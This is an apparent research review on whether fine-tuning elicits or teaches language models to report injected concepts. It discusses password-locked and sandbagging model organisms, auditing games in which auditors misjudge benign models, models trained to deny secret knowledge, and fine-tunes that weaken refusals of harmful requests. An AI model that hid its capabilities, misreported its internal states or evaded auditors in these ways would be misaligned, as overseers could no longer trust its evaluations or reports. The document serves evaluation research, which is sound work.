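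The quality of the demonstrations also matters. On the task of explaining mistakes in programs, the fine-tuned models stayed well below the ceiling no matter how many reference explanations they trained on. The hidden skill came from reinforcement learning, and the locked model probably couldn't reproduce the reference explanations well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own explanations instead, most of the shortfall disappeared. A self-report fine-tune could fall short in the same way if its target answers use wording that is hard for the model to imitate.

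Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B itself but often stayed far below the ceiling. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a more recent experiment with weak supervision. The model gave deliberately wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. The trainers had ten verified answers and otherwise relied on weaker models to judge it, but they could still train the behaviour away. Label quality would be a serious problem for reports on naturally occurring states, where the trainer has to guess the right answer, but it is not a problem in injection experiments, because the experimenter knows which trials have a vector.

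### How far an unlock spreads

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as algebra, and tested them on the others. On MATH, performance recovered as fully as if the demonstrations had come from every domain. On MMLU, the transfer was usually good but varied by subject. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, unlocking also transferred between the two.

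They then gave each domain its own password and trained the model to answer badly when it saw the password for a different domain. Demonstrations from one domain still unlocked the others about as well as before, although these passwords hid the model's skills less completely to begin with. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that correct answers in general may be more salient to a model than correct answers in a particular domain, such as biology.

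The lock also spread to a domain left out of the locking data. The model performed badly there anyway, and training on that domain was no more efficient than training on a domain with an explicit lock. Similarly, post-training that teaches a model to deny having feelings might also make it deny injected concepts, even if no training example mentioned them. In that case, asking about a state that post-training never covered would not get around the denial.

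Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a narrow lock can behave very differently. Sandbagging means hiding one's true abilities in a test. One of their teams trained two copies of Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. One copy, Cedar, imitated the smaller model on a wide range of tasks. The other, Oak, did so only on computer-security puzzles that required tools.

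Training Cedar on one solved science question raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 percentage points. Training Oak on a solved reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but didn't improve its score on the security puzzles. Oak's hidden skill came back only after a demonstration of a security puzzle. So if a self-report fine-tune works for injected concepts but doesn't transfer to another internal state, the model might still be able to report that state. If it does transfer, the fine-tune may have elicited a skill hidden by a broad lock, or it may have taught the model a new general rule.

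### Locks that are harder to open

Greenblatt and colleagues used a toy task to check whether their locks were unusually shallow. They trained transformers with 18 million parameters to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. The weak policy left the digits unchanged for 16 of the 32 functions. Some models learned every function first and were locked in a later fine-tune, while others trained on the locked data from the start. Models locked from the start needed 2 to 4 times as much data to recover to the same level. A longer locking fine-tune also made recovery harder.

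All of these models eventually unlocked, and the number of examples needed was still small. But a factor of four matters when researchers use a learning curve to tell elicitation from teaching. If pretraining text rarely contains accurate self-reports and post-training then discourages them, an ordinary model might need several times as many examples as a freshly locked one, even if it had nothing new to learn.

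In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used circuit-breaking to make their models harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes this method as training the model's internal representations, and not only its output, to differ when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both standard password-locked models and circuit-broken ones. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations, recovered it from neither. When the circuit-broken models had to write programs, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability.

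A standard lock resembles a withheld report, since the training that creates it acts on the answer. Circuit-breaking seems closer to breaking the connection between a signal and the answer. Fine-tuning could undo either, so its success doesn't show which one was there. Failed prompts also don't prove that a skill is missing. In the programming task, Hofstätter and colleagues had hidden a skill that no prompt in their study brought out.

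Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, offer an explanation for why steering so often fails. In eleven password-locked models, they replaced the activation along one direction with its value from an honest run, which recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the value came close to the honest one, then rose. Because this kind of lock has a threshold, moderate steering has no visible effect, and setting the activation to zero often fails too.

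Denials in ordinary models may work differently, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* raised detection just by suppressing the activity behind refusals. Le and colleagues also found that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each hide a skill along a different direction. A lock made by fine-tuning is therefore an imperfect model of a denial that arose another way.

Gates may also occur naturally. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes interventions on a "gate", which affects whether a model reports a change to its activations, and on a "router", which affects where the model locates the change. The existence of a gate doesn't show that the model is holding a report back, because a working detector also needs something that separates strong signals from noise.

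### Rewards instead of demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to judge the model's own attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it could recover most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes if the locked model sometimes succeeded without its password. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems. It failed when the locked model imitated a fixed random distribution over tokens, because there was nothing useful to reward. It often helped to fine-tune the model briefly on mediocre demonstrations before the reinforcement learning.

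A model that almost always denies injections has the same problem. At the 0.3% probability of "yes" that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured, 1,000 injection trials would produce about three correct detections, while the model would earn a reward for saying "no" on every trial without an injection. It could easily keep saying "no" every time, and this failure would be very weak evidence about whether it could detect the vectors.

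### Training on the weak model's answers

As a sanity check, Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from the weak model. The locked model was already imitating the weak model's answers, so more of them should not have improved it, but correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

The effect was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, and it was strongest when training lasted four times as long as in the main experiments. The researchers tried several ways to remove it but found a robust one only for MMLU, where they changed the answers used to build the lock. In preliminary results on the toy task, the effect appeared only in models that had been locked by fine-tuning. One plausible explanation is that these locks are shallow, so almost any further training weakens them a little. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting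 Latent Knowledge*, likewise found that earlier kinds of withholding models stopped withholding information after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

This complicates any control that uses bad labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on correctly labelled injections raises a model's detection rate, net of false positives, from 5% to 45%, and that the same fine-tune with shuffled labels raises it from 5% to 20%. Shuffled labels can't teach the link between an injection and the right answer, so the control's 15-point gain is the best evidence in the experiment that the model already had some ability. Subtracting that gain to isolate the effect of correct labels removes part of the elicitation, and the remaining 25 points could still be either elicitation or teaching.

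A control that shows no improvement is also hard to interpret. On two of the four tasks, training on the weak model's answers recovered none of the hidden skill, although the model certainly had it and training on good demonstrations restored it. A model whose self-reports improve only when it is trained on correct labels could therefore have had the ability all along.

Training that doesn't demonstrate the task has mixed effects on models that withhold or lie. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on general anti-deception data was among the best ways to make deliberately dishonest models honest. Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar and Oak to stop refusing requests, but this recovered none of the hidden performance, and scores mostly fell.

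Only some training seems to overcome the denials of ordinary models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used the same training method throughout, but how much its preference pairs helped depended on whether the preferred answers affirmed or denied inner states.

### Gains in models that hide nothing

If a single demonstration raises a model's score sharply, an evaluator may conclude that the model was hiding something. Taylor and colleagues tested this inference in a game between two teams. One team prepared five models: Cedar, Oak and three that hid nothing. The other team had to work out which were sandbagging. It classified one of the five correctly when it could not train the models, and two when it could.

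Training was the auditors' best tool. For each task, they trained the model many times on one correct solution from a stronger model and kept the version that improved most. This fully recovered Cedar's hidden performance and, in later tests, Oak's. But some benign models improved too. Baobab, which had been trained to use double negatives, gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and the auditors kept their wrong verdict that it was sandbagging on that test. Llama-3.1-8B, which they knew to be benign, gained 10 points on a group of reasoning tasks.

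Some of these gains may be noise, because picking the best of several versions by their test scores favours lucky results. Others probably reflect ordinary under-elicitation, where a model performs below its ability even though it was never trained to hide it. Llama-3.1-8B gained the same 10 points on reasoning after training on a programming demonstration, which contained no solutions to the reasoning problems.

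In tic-tac-toe, a single demonstration seems to have taught most models how to win. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win every game by memorising the handful of moves in the demonstration. Most models, including benign ones, ended up near 100%, and the curve would have looked like perfect elicitation from one example. A self-report experiment allows the same shortcut if, for instance, every injection uses the same vector at the same strength.

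Gains can also exceed what the lock concealed. The password raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by 13 points, whereas one demonstration raised it by about 35, a recovery of roughly 270% by the formula above. Cedar also ended up scoring higher than it had with the password on every task the auditors trained it on. In both models, the fine-tune removed the lock and then improved performance further. Similarly, part of the gain from a self-report fine-tune could come from elicitation and part from new learning.

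The game involved only two locked models, both made from Llama-3.3-70B, which is too few to estimate the rate of false alarms reliably. Still, a large improvement from one example is not enough to show that a model was withholding something. The problem is harder for self-reports, because nobody has a set of models known to have no hidden ability to report their states.

### What a locked self-report would look like

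A locked model first learned its skill, or at least trained on it, and researchers can use the password to confirm that the skill survived. Nobody knows, however, whether an ordinary model could ever make a given self-report before it was fine-tuned to do so. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that the strong behaviour may be unusually salient and easy to bring back because they trained it into their models on purpose. An ability that is hidden for some other reason could take more examples to elicit, so the number they needed is probably an underestimate for such abilities.

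*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows how hard an ordinary model is to interpret. The experimenters injected a pain state that changed the model's behaviour and that they could still read from its activations at the point where it formed its answer. Only one of their methods of asking drew out more reports than the matched controls, by 2.2 percentage points. Yet they could train the model to name the state without error. With a password-locked model, they could have entered the password to check whether it could name the state before training, but they had no such test for this model.

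Earlier versions of the same model can partly replace the password. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which sentence had changed. They compared its answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe identified the right sentence in OLMo 3 32B 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

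The signal was present long before the model reported it, and the probe reached 37.2% even with random weights. A researcher who can read a state from the activations therefore can't assume that the model once reported it and later learned not to. The case for a withheld report would be much stronger if an early checkpoint made the report and a later one didn't. Not finding such an early checkpoint is weaker evidence against withholding, because the result depends heavily on the test. When Rubin and colleagues injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

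A password-locked self-report would be a more direct test. The experimenter would start with a model that reports injected concepts accurately, or train one until it does. The experimenter would then train the model, on trials with and without injections, to answer correctly when given a password and otherwise to imitate an ordinary model that denies an injection whether or not there was one. The password must not reveal which trials have an injection. Before trying to unlock the model, the experimenter would test it on new concepts to confirm that it detects injections with the password and denies them without it.

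No published model seems to combine all of this, although the parts exist. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), fine-tuned models learned to detect and name injected concepts, which covers the first step. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues came close to the second in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) by training models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. They recovered the secret most effectively by writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting it continue. These models misreport their own knowledge, so they are the nearest thing to a locked self-report, but the hidden item is a fact rather than a passing internal state. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a test scenario in which a user wants help training a model to deny injected thoughts, but that model is fictional.

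The choice of starting model would matter. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several ordinary models 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly said yes to three of them and Llama-3.1-8B to six, while Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made no such errors. The paper also found that Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to hidden objectives and similar traits 17% to 27% of the time. Locking such a model would hide a report that was already unreliable. Adding a lock also doesn't teach the model that it has one. When Taylor and colleagues' auditors questioned Cedar and Oak, the two models did not incriminate themselves more often than the benign models did.

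The experimenter would also have to make sure the state survives the fine-tune. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li took models with secret instructions and trained them to give honest self-reports. The models frequently stopped following the secret instructions, so their reports then described a behaviour that had disappeared. Injected concepts are safer in this respect, because the experimenter adds the vector again on every trial.

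A locked model would show how quickly a known report comes back, but researchers would also need to measure how quickly the same model learns a report it can't already make. They could assign each concept a random code word, which no earlier training could have taught, and train the model to answer with the code for whichever concept they inject. If an ordinary model learned to report injections about as fast as the locked model recovered the skill, and much faster than it learned the codes, elicitation would be the more plausible explanation. This comparison requires the codes to be about as hard to learn as the ordinary report. They would be harder if the model could make that report just by checking whether its activations exceeded a certain size.

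## Fine-tunes on injected concepts and how far they transfer

Several teams have fine-tuned ordinary models to report injected concepts, then tested them on injections unlike those in training. How well the reporting transfers gives some idea of what the models learned.

### Training on 500 concepts

The most detailed of these studies is Rivera and Africa's *Steering Awareness*, the 2026 revision of a paper from November 2025. They fine-tuned seven open models, including Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with vectors for 500 concepts, each injected about two thirds of the way through the model. The training data covered four conditions, including a concept vector, no vector and random noise. The target answer reported an injected thought and named the concept when there was a concept vector, and denied an injected thought when there was no vector or only noise.

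Rivera and Africa trained a LoRA adapter of rank 32 on 6,828 examples about injections and an equal number of ordinary instructions, included to preserve the model's general behaviour. They tested it on 121 concepts left out of the training. Before training, the models detected 0% to 8% of injections. Afterwards, they detected 43% to 95.5%. In the main results, none of them claimed an injection on trials without one, although false positive rates were 4% to 6% in another test in the same paper.

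The published measurements are too infrequent to show how quickly the models learned. Detection of new concepts rose from 0% to about 70% during the first pass through the data, reached 80% to 90% in the next two, and barely improved in the fourth. Rivera and Africa saved the model once per pass, so the first measurement came after roughly 3,000 injections and 3,000 trials that called for a denial. The initial improvement could have come within the first ten examples or only after the first 2,000.

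The paper's first version, *Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025), was much smaller. It used one model, DeepSeek-7B, with 40 training concepts and 20 held-out ones, and added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. Before training, the model detected 3 of 240 injections and usually replied that an AI language model cannot detect thoughts. After training, it detected 95% of injections of held-out concepts. It also named the right concept in 85% of trials at the lowest of the four injection strengths, but this fell to 55% at the highest, partly because the model got stuck repeating itself.

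The two versions used 40 and 500 training concepts, but they also differ in their test concepts, adapter design, learning rate and scoring, and the later one added the ordinary instructions. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training on more concepts, even though the smaller study already reached 95% and the larger one did no better.

The absence of false positives is also less impressive than it looks. A control trial, which has no injection, contains only the question. Fonseca Rivera trained with five wordings of that question. If the tests used the same five, the 60 control trials contained at most five different texts, and the model had already learned to answer each with a denial. It could have succeeded by learning its normal activations on those five texts and reporting any departure from them. The noise trials in the later version make this shortcut less useful,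 because the model has to ignore noise vectors, which also change its activations.

### The bias towards "yes"

An injection can make a model more likely to say "yes" even if the model has detected nothing. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B. A model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits determines how probable the words are relative to each other. If "yes" and "no" are the only options:

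*L* = logit(yes) − logit(no)

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*))

Hahami and colleagues injected vectors at 40 combinations of layer and strength. They measured how much each injection raised *L* when they asked about an injected thought and when they asked factual questions whose answer is no, as in Lindsey's control. The two increases were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006. This correlation is evidence against the model sensing the injection, since the factual questions have nothing to do with injections, although an appendix to the paper cites it as evidence that the model does.

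In the same group's earlier paper, *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), *L* averaged −3.96 on the detection question without an injection, or a 1.9% probability of "yes". The strongest injection into the first layer raised *L* by 3.19 on that question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. The researchers counted any rise above the baseline as a detection, which gave an apparent accuracy of 97.3%. But the probability of "yes" was still about 32%, so the model's most likely answer was "no".

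This bias could make a fine-tune look successful when the model has learned nothing about injections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fine-tune only weakens the model's default denial, moving *L* from −4 to −1. If an injection adds 3.2 to *L* on any question, *L* is now 2.2 with an injection and −1 without one. A model that always gives its most probable answer would then report every injection with no false positives. Control trials without an injection can't reveal this, so the researcher would have to inject vectors while asking the fine-tuned model unrelated questions.

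The bias toward affirmative answers varies a lot between models. Lindsey found no increase in affirmative answers to unrelated questions in Claude, and Lederman and Mahowald found very little on factual questions in their two large models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that answers to factual questions also hardly shifted in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but answers to confusing questions shifted by up to 25.8%. *Introspection or confusion?* found the same pattern on detection and control questions in Mistral 22B, and the effect also appeared in Qwen and Llama models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

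Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. *Introspection or entropy* points out that a large change in logits can have almost no effect on the answer. If *L* rises from −10 to −6, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.005% to 0.25%, but if it rises from −2 to 2, the probability goes from 12% to 88%. A control based only on the answers could therefore miss a bias that affects answers to questions where the model is less confident.

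The article compared logits in 14 open models. On average, injections shifted answers towards "yes" no more on the detection question than on factual ones, but models varied widely. The shift on the detection question was 4.14 logits larger in Qwen-1.7B and 2.83 logits smaller in Qwen-32B. The experiment also used questions whose correct answer is yes, such as whether the Earth is round. Injections tended to make both confident "yes" and confident "no" answers less certain, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't fully explain the results. In a reply, a member of Pearson-Vogel's team objected that the vector stayed active while the model was answering. Their own experiment removes the vector before the question, so it is less likely to push the answer directly.

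The noise trials in *Steering Awareness* partly protect against this problem. If all vectors of a given length made "yes" equally more likely, a weaker default denial would lead the model to answer "yes" to noise as well. But noise might affect the answer less than a concept vector does, so the model could reject noise and still be biased toward "yes" when a concept is injected.

### Finding the altered sentence

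Much as Rubin and colleagues did with nine sentences, Hahami and colleagues asked the model which of ten numbered sentences contained the injection. Because this isn't a yes/no question, a general tendency to say "yes" can't raise the model's score. They took the sentence number with the highest logit as the model's answer. They also moved the injection through all ten positions while keeping the sentences the same, so a model that always gives the same number gets 10%.

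Models can be good at locating an injection without being fine-tuned for it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Llama-3.1-8B found the right sentence in 88% of trials when the injection was at layer 2, but performed at or below chance when it was at layer 11 or later. In the layer right after the injection, all 32 attention heads, which move information between token positions, increased their attention most to the altered sentence. The correct number then emerged gradually in the output over the next 15 or so layers. A late injection leaves fewer layers to move the information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

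*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* used a harder version, with ten candidate tokens and the option to answer that nothing had changed. Three models not trained on the task, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. The researchers had first tuned the injection layer and strength and kept the 300 easiest concepts, so these figures describe favourable conditions. Random vectors of the same length gave results below chance, which suggests that the models were responding to the vector's direction and not just its size.

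Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples per pass for three passes. Each example contained ten sentences, one injection and the correct number as the label. In the most successful version, they injected concept vectors at randomly chosen layers and at four strengths. They tested the models on 50 held-out concepts and averaged the results over many combinations of layer and strength.

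| Model | Average before | Average after | Best setting before | Best setting after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 100% | 100% |

The figures of 100% before training are not very reliable. Elsewhere, the paper reports best results of about 65% and 88% for the untrained 3B and 8B models, on what seems to be an easier task with five sentences. In both sets of results, though, the 3B and 8B models did well at some settings before training and Llama-1B did not.

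### Transfer from new concepts to new tasks

**New concepts** are the held-out states closest to the training data, and the fine-tune transferred well to them. Rivera and Africa tested everyday objects, abstract nouns, verbs and adjectives, specialised formats such as Python code, and words in 13 languages. Gemma 2 9B detected 86.7% to 95% of each group and correctly named 68.3% to 85%. However, most of these categories were also in the training set, whose 500 concepts included verbs, adjectives, abstract nouns, technical terms and foreign words.

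The new vectors were also made the same way as the training vectors. If this gives them all a common component, a model can detect a new concept from that component without interpreting the rest. Naming the concept is better evidence that the model uses the vector's content. In Fonseca Rivera's version, the model named training concepts correctly in 95% of trials and held-out ones in 85% at the lowest strength. In one error, it reported "origami" as "lie", a training concept.

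**New strengths** were hardly tested. Both versions of Rivera's study used the same strengths in training and in the main tests. Hahami and colleagues also trained and tested localization at strengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10. A detector that works only between the lowest and highest trained strengths would have passed all these tests.

Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman note in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling* that the models in *Steering Awareness* succeed only at injection strengths above 1. When they trained Gemma 3 27B at a strength of 1, it reached 100% detection and 84% identification on new concepts. So models can learn to detect weak injections, but it is unclear whether a model trained only on strong ones would report them.

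**New layers** gave mixed results. Gemma 2 9B, trained with injections at 67% of its depth, detected 88% of injections at 50% depth and 87% at 83% depth, but only 12% at 25% depth. (The paper's figures for layers vary somewhat between sets of results.) Rivera and Africa suggest that detection failed at 25% depth because early layers have not yet formed meaningful representations of concepts. Yet the untrained Llama-3.1-8B located injections best in its earliest layers. The models and tasks differ, but this makes it at least as plausible that Gemma had learned what an injection looks like near the trained depth.

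Hahami and colleagues have more direct evidence that the training layer matters. Llama-1B averaged 28.2% across the tested layers and strengths when they always injected at layer 3 during training, and 60.6% when they varied the layer. Varying the layer meant training on some states that were held out in the layer-3 run, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model transfers better to unseen layers.

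**New token positions** had little effect on detection. Gemma 2 9B detected 88% of injections at the first token, 93% at a middle token and 84% at the last token, the default. The same default setting scored 91% in the layer experiment, so differences of a few percentage points between positions probably mean little.

**New ways of constructing the vector** showed the clearest limit on transfer. The training vectors came from subtracting average activations. Rivera and Africa built other vectors for the same concepts with several statistical methods, such as training a classifier to recognise the concept and using its weights, or finding the direction along which the activations vary most. They scaled all the vectors to the same length. Detection remained high when a new vector pointed in nearly the same direction as those made by subtraction, and fell to near zero when the directions were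 poorly aligned.

This is hard to reconcile with a general ability to notice that something is unusual, because a poorly aligned vector changes the activations by just as much, but the model reports nothing. Such vectors may not represent the intended concept well, in which case there may be no "thought" to notice. But then the model has learned to report a certain family of directions, not tampering in general.

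Rivera and Africa had trained the models to reject random noise, so using new noise vectors tests whether that training generalises, not whether the models independently recognise noise as meaningless. Denying an "injected thought" after a noise injection is also correct only if the phrase means a concept. If the question is whether someone changed the activations, the denial is wrong.

**New tasks** are even further from training. Hahami and colleagues trained models to find the altered sentence, then injected two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. Llama-1B's average score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Guessing would give 50%, though they present the result as generalisation to a task the model never trained on. The 52.2% also comes from a different fine-tune than the 60.6% in the table, one that also trained the model to name the concept. The model that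 was best at finding the altered sentence scored only 47.8% on comparing strengths.

The untrained model's score of 30.2% is oddly low. Each pair of sentences appeared twice, with the strengths swapped, so a model that always chose the first sentence would score exactly 50%. If the scoring worked as described, the untrained model chose the weaker injection about 70% of the time. Its answers already depended on strength, but in the wrong direction, and reversing all of them would have scored higher than the fine-tuned model did.

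Llama-1B's best score on strength comparison rose from 49.9% to 100%, which suggests that the training transferred at some settings. But its average stayed close to 50%, so it must have scored below chance at others. One of the three strength pairs used an injection of 50, five times the highest strength in training. The model may have picked whichever injection looked more like the trained ones, but the published averages don't show whether it failed on that pair.

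Thompson and colleagues also found limited transfer between tasks. They trained one adapter only to detect injections and another to detect and name them. Learning to detect helped little with naming. Neither kind of training transferred well to judging an injected concept's category or to thinking about a concept on request, which the researchers measured in the activations. If training simply removed a general reluctance to report thoughts, learning to detect should also have helped with naming. The limited transfer is therefore evidence against that explanation, though weaker evidence if detection and naming rely on separate mechanisms.

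Transfer to **naturally occurring states** would be the furthest step, since all of these tests involve a vector that an experimenter added. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, classifies Rivera's and Hahami's studies as training models to report events outside their normal operation. Geiping instead trained models to report facts about their ordinary processing. For example, some models send each token through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a question might be which expert ranked first for the word "cat" in layer 17.

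The models learned to answer such questions, although some quantities, such as the share of weight given to the leading expert, seemed impossible to learn. An expert's number is arbitrary, like a random code word for a concept, so earlier training is unlikely to have taught the model to report it. The fine-tuning is therefore a fairly clear case of teaching, at least for the link between the state and its name. The trained models also did better than chance at reporting most kinds of artificial changes to the choice of expert, so training on natural states transferred to injected ones. The studies by Rivera and Hahami both leave open whether training transfers in the direction that matters for them, from injected concepts to natural states.

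### A new ability or a wider working range

In Hahami and colleagues' results, Llama-1B is the model most likely to have learned a new skill from fine-tuning. Before training, it located only 15.4% of injections even at its best setting, close to the 10% expected from guessing. After training, it located 100% at some settings and 60.6% on average. The reported result came after two passes, or 2,000 examples. Each choice among ten sentences carries at most 3.3 bits, so the labels could have supplied up to about 6,600 bits. The model may have needed less, but there are no results for smaller datasets.

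The 3B and 8B models look different. They could already do the task under good conditions, and training made them succeed at more layers and strengths. For these models, a wider working range describes the gain better than a new skill does. But the gain may not all be elicitation. A model that succeeds at layer 3 but not at layer 12 may have to learn how to use the signal from layer 12, even though the question and answer format stay the same.

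The averages may also understate the larger models' gains. The paper describes the random training injections as covering layers 0 to 15, which is all of Llama-1B's 16 layers but only half of Llama-8B's 32. The tests on Llama-8B covered every third layer, so about half of the tested layers were beyond the trained range. Injections there also have fewer remaining layers through which to affect the answer. Comparing Llama-1B's gain of 51 percentage points with Llama-8B's gain of 11.5 therefore mixes the effect of model size with the effect of testing on untrained layers.

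Hahami and colleagues conclude that even their smallest model had what it needed for introspection and lacked only the right training signal. This must be true in a weak sense, since Rubin and colleagues' probe could sometimes find the altered sentence even in a model with random weights. It is more useful to ask whether Llama-1B already computed something close to the answer.

The same fine-tune with random noise instead of concept vectors raised Llama-1B's average to only 14.9%. If the model had learned to look for any large change, noise should have worked about as well. The model may already have processed meaningful directions in a way that made them easier to locate, or it may have learned directions similar to those in the test. The 8B model's noise results don't help settle this because its average appears as 16.8% in one place in the paper and 10% in another.

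### What training changes inside the model

Rivera and Africa examined how Gemma 2 9B processes a vector between the injection at layer 28 and the last layer, 41. For each concept they measured the change that the injection eventually produced in the final activations. They then looked for a single rule that would predict this change from the original vector:

Δ = *A* · *v* + *b*

Rivera and Africa used an affine map, Δ = *Av* + *b*, to predict the change Δ at the last layer from the injected vector *v*. The matrix *A* can rotate and stretch the vector, and *b* is a constant shift. They fitted *A* and *b* on 140 concepts, then compared the predicted and real directions for new concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The map scored 0.85, compared with 0.44 for a rule that only rescales the vector and 0.31 for one that only adds a constant.

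In the fine-tuned model, this transformation turned the vectors for different concepts towards a common "detection direction". The original vector for "anger" had almost no effect on the score for "Yes" or "No", but the transformed vector raised the score for "Yes" by about 96 and lowered the score for "No" by about 156. The transformation also suppressed the word for the concept itself. Naming the concept may therefore depend on a different mechanism, which would fit Thompson and colleagues' finding that learning to detect injections does little to help a model name the injected concepts.

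The original model had a similar structure. A map fitted to it scored 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the fine-tuned model in the same comparison, but the two maps sent the vectors in different directions. When Rivera and Africa injected the change predicted by each map into the fine-tuned model, only the one from the fine-tuned model's own map triggered a report. They conclude that training redirected an existing computation towards the answer rather than building a new one.

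The evidence for the redirection is stronger than the evidence for an existing detector. The later layers of any model will transform an added vector, and a simple map may describe that transformation well even if nothing in the model uses it to detect injections. The experiment shows that, even before training, information about the vector reached the last layer, but not that the original model had already classified its state as unusual.

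This fits the idea that the original model has a latent signal that doesn't affect its answer. It fits less well with the idea that the model detects the injection but withholds the report. If the original model had already computed "there is an injection" and only suppressed the answer, one might expect its version of the signal to trigger a report in a model that no longer suppresses it. The test isn't decisive, because training may also have changed which signals the model responds to. In some models, a small change can apparently be enough to improve detection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, one trained bias vector raised detection of held-out concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false positives.

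The trained detector also seems to be spread across many parts of the network. Removing the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed Gemma's detection rate by less than 3%. For "anger", detection gradually disappeared as Rivera and Africa froze the attention in more of the later layers. By contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found that one or two heads in a single layer strongly influenced which position its untrained models reported. Trained and untrained models may therefore rely on different mechanisms for their reports, but the models, tasks and interventions were too different for a firm comparison.

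### Costs to general ability and refusal

Localization training by Hahami and colleagues lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an amount that depended on the training setup. With random layers and concept vectors, Llama-1B's score fell from 49.1% to 46.7%, and Llama-8B's from 69.6% to 67.7%. With injections always at layer 3, the scores fell to 43.6% and 61.8%. A drop of nearly eight points is substantial for a fine-tune unrelated to general knowledge, though the paper describes the losses as negligible or modest. Scores on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, changed little.

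The effect on refusals was larger in Rivera and Africa's study. They tested Qwen 2.5 32B on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. With no vector active, the model complied with 1% of them before the fine-tune and 23% afterwards, even though half of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions. When they injected a vector that encourages compliance at the highest strength, the original model complied with 19% of the requests and the fine-tuned one with 55%, so learning to detect injections evidently did not help the model resist this one.

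Weaker refusals could also explain part of the improvement in self-reports, since suppressing refusals was enough to raise detection in Gemma3-27B. To help test this, researchers could train a copy of Qwen 2.5 32B on only the ordinary instructions until it complied with about as many harmful requests as the model also trained on the labelled examples. If that copy also began to report injections, at least part of the gain would not have come from the labelled examples.

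## Obtaining reports without training on many weights

If a model starts to report injected concepts when only its prompt changes, fine-tuning cannot have taught it the skill, because its weights have not changed. Researchers have obtained such reports by rewording the prompt, adding worked examples to it, editing the model's activations, and training a single vector. All four methods can teach a model less than the LoRA adapters that turned ordinary models into detectors, but worked examples and a trained vector can still teach it something.

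### Changing the prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a document to raise the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Without an injection, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The document also includes the summary of Lindsey's paper, which reports that models sometimes notice injected concepts.

The document seems to have increased the injection's effect on the answer, as well as making the model readier to agree. An injection raised *L*, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", by about 0.4 without the document and by 4.4 with it. (The first figure is rough because it comes from two very small rounded percentages.) If the document had only weakened a fixed tendency to say no, the injection would still have added about 0.4, and the probability of "yes" would have gone from 0.8% to about 1.2%.

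The shift of 0.1 percentage points without the document is weak evidence on its own, because injections moved the answers to plain factual questions by up to 0.2 points. In a post about their work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argue that even a tiny shift shows some introspective ability, because the circuits behind it favour "yes" only when there is an injection. But the shifts on factual questions also depend on the injection. The signal in the intermediate layers is better evidence. With the most effective prompts, the probability of "yes" in those layers came close to 100% after an injection.

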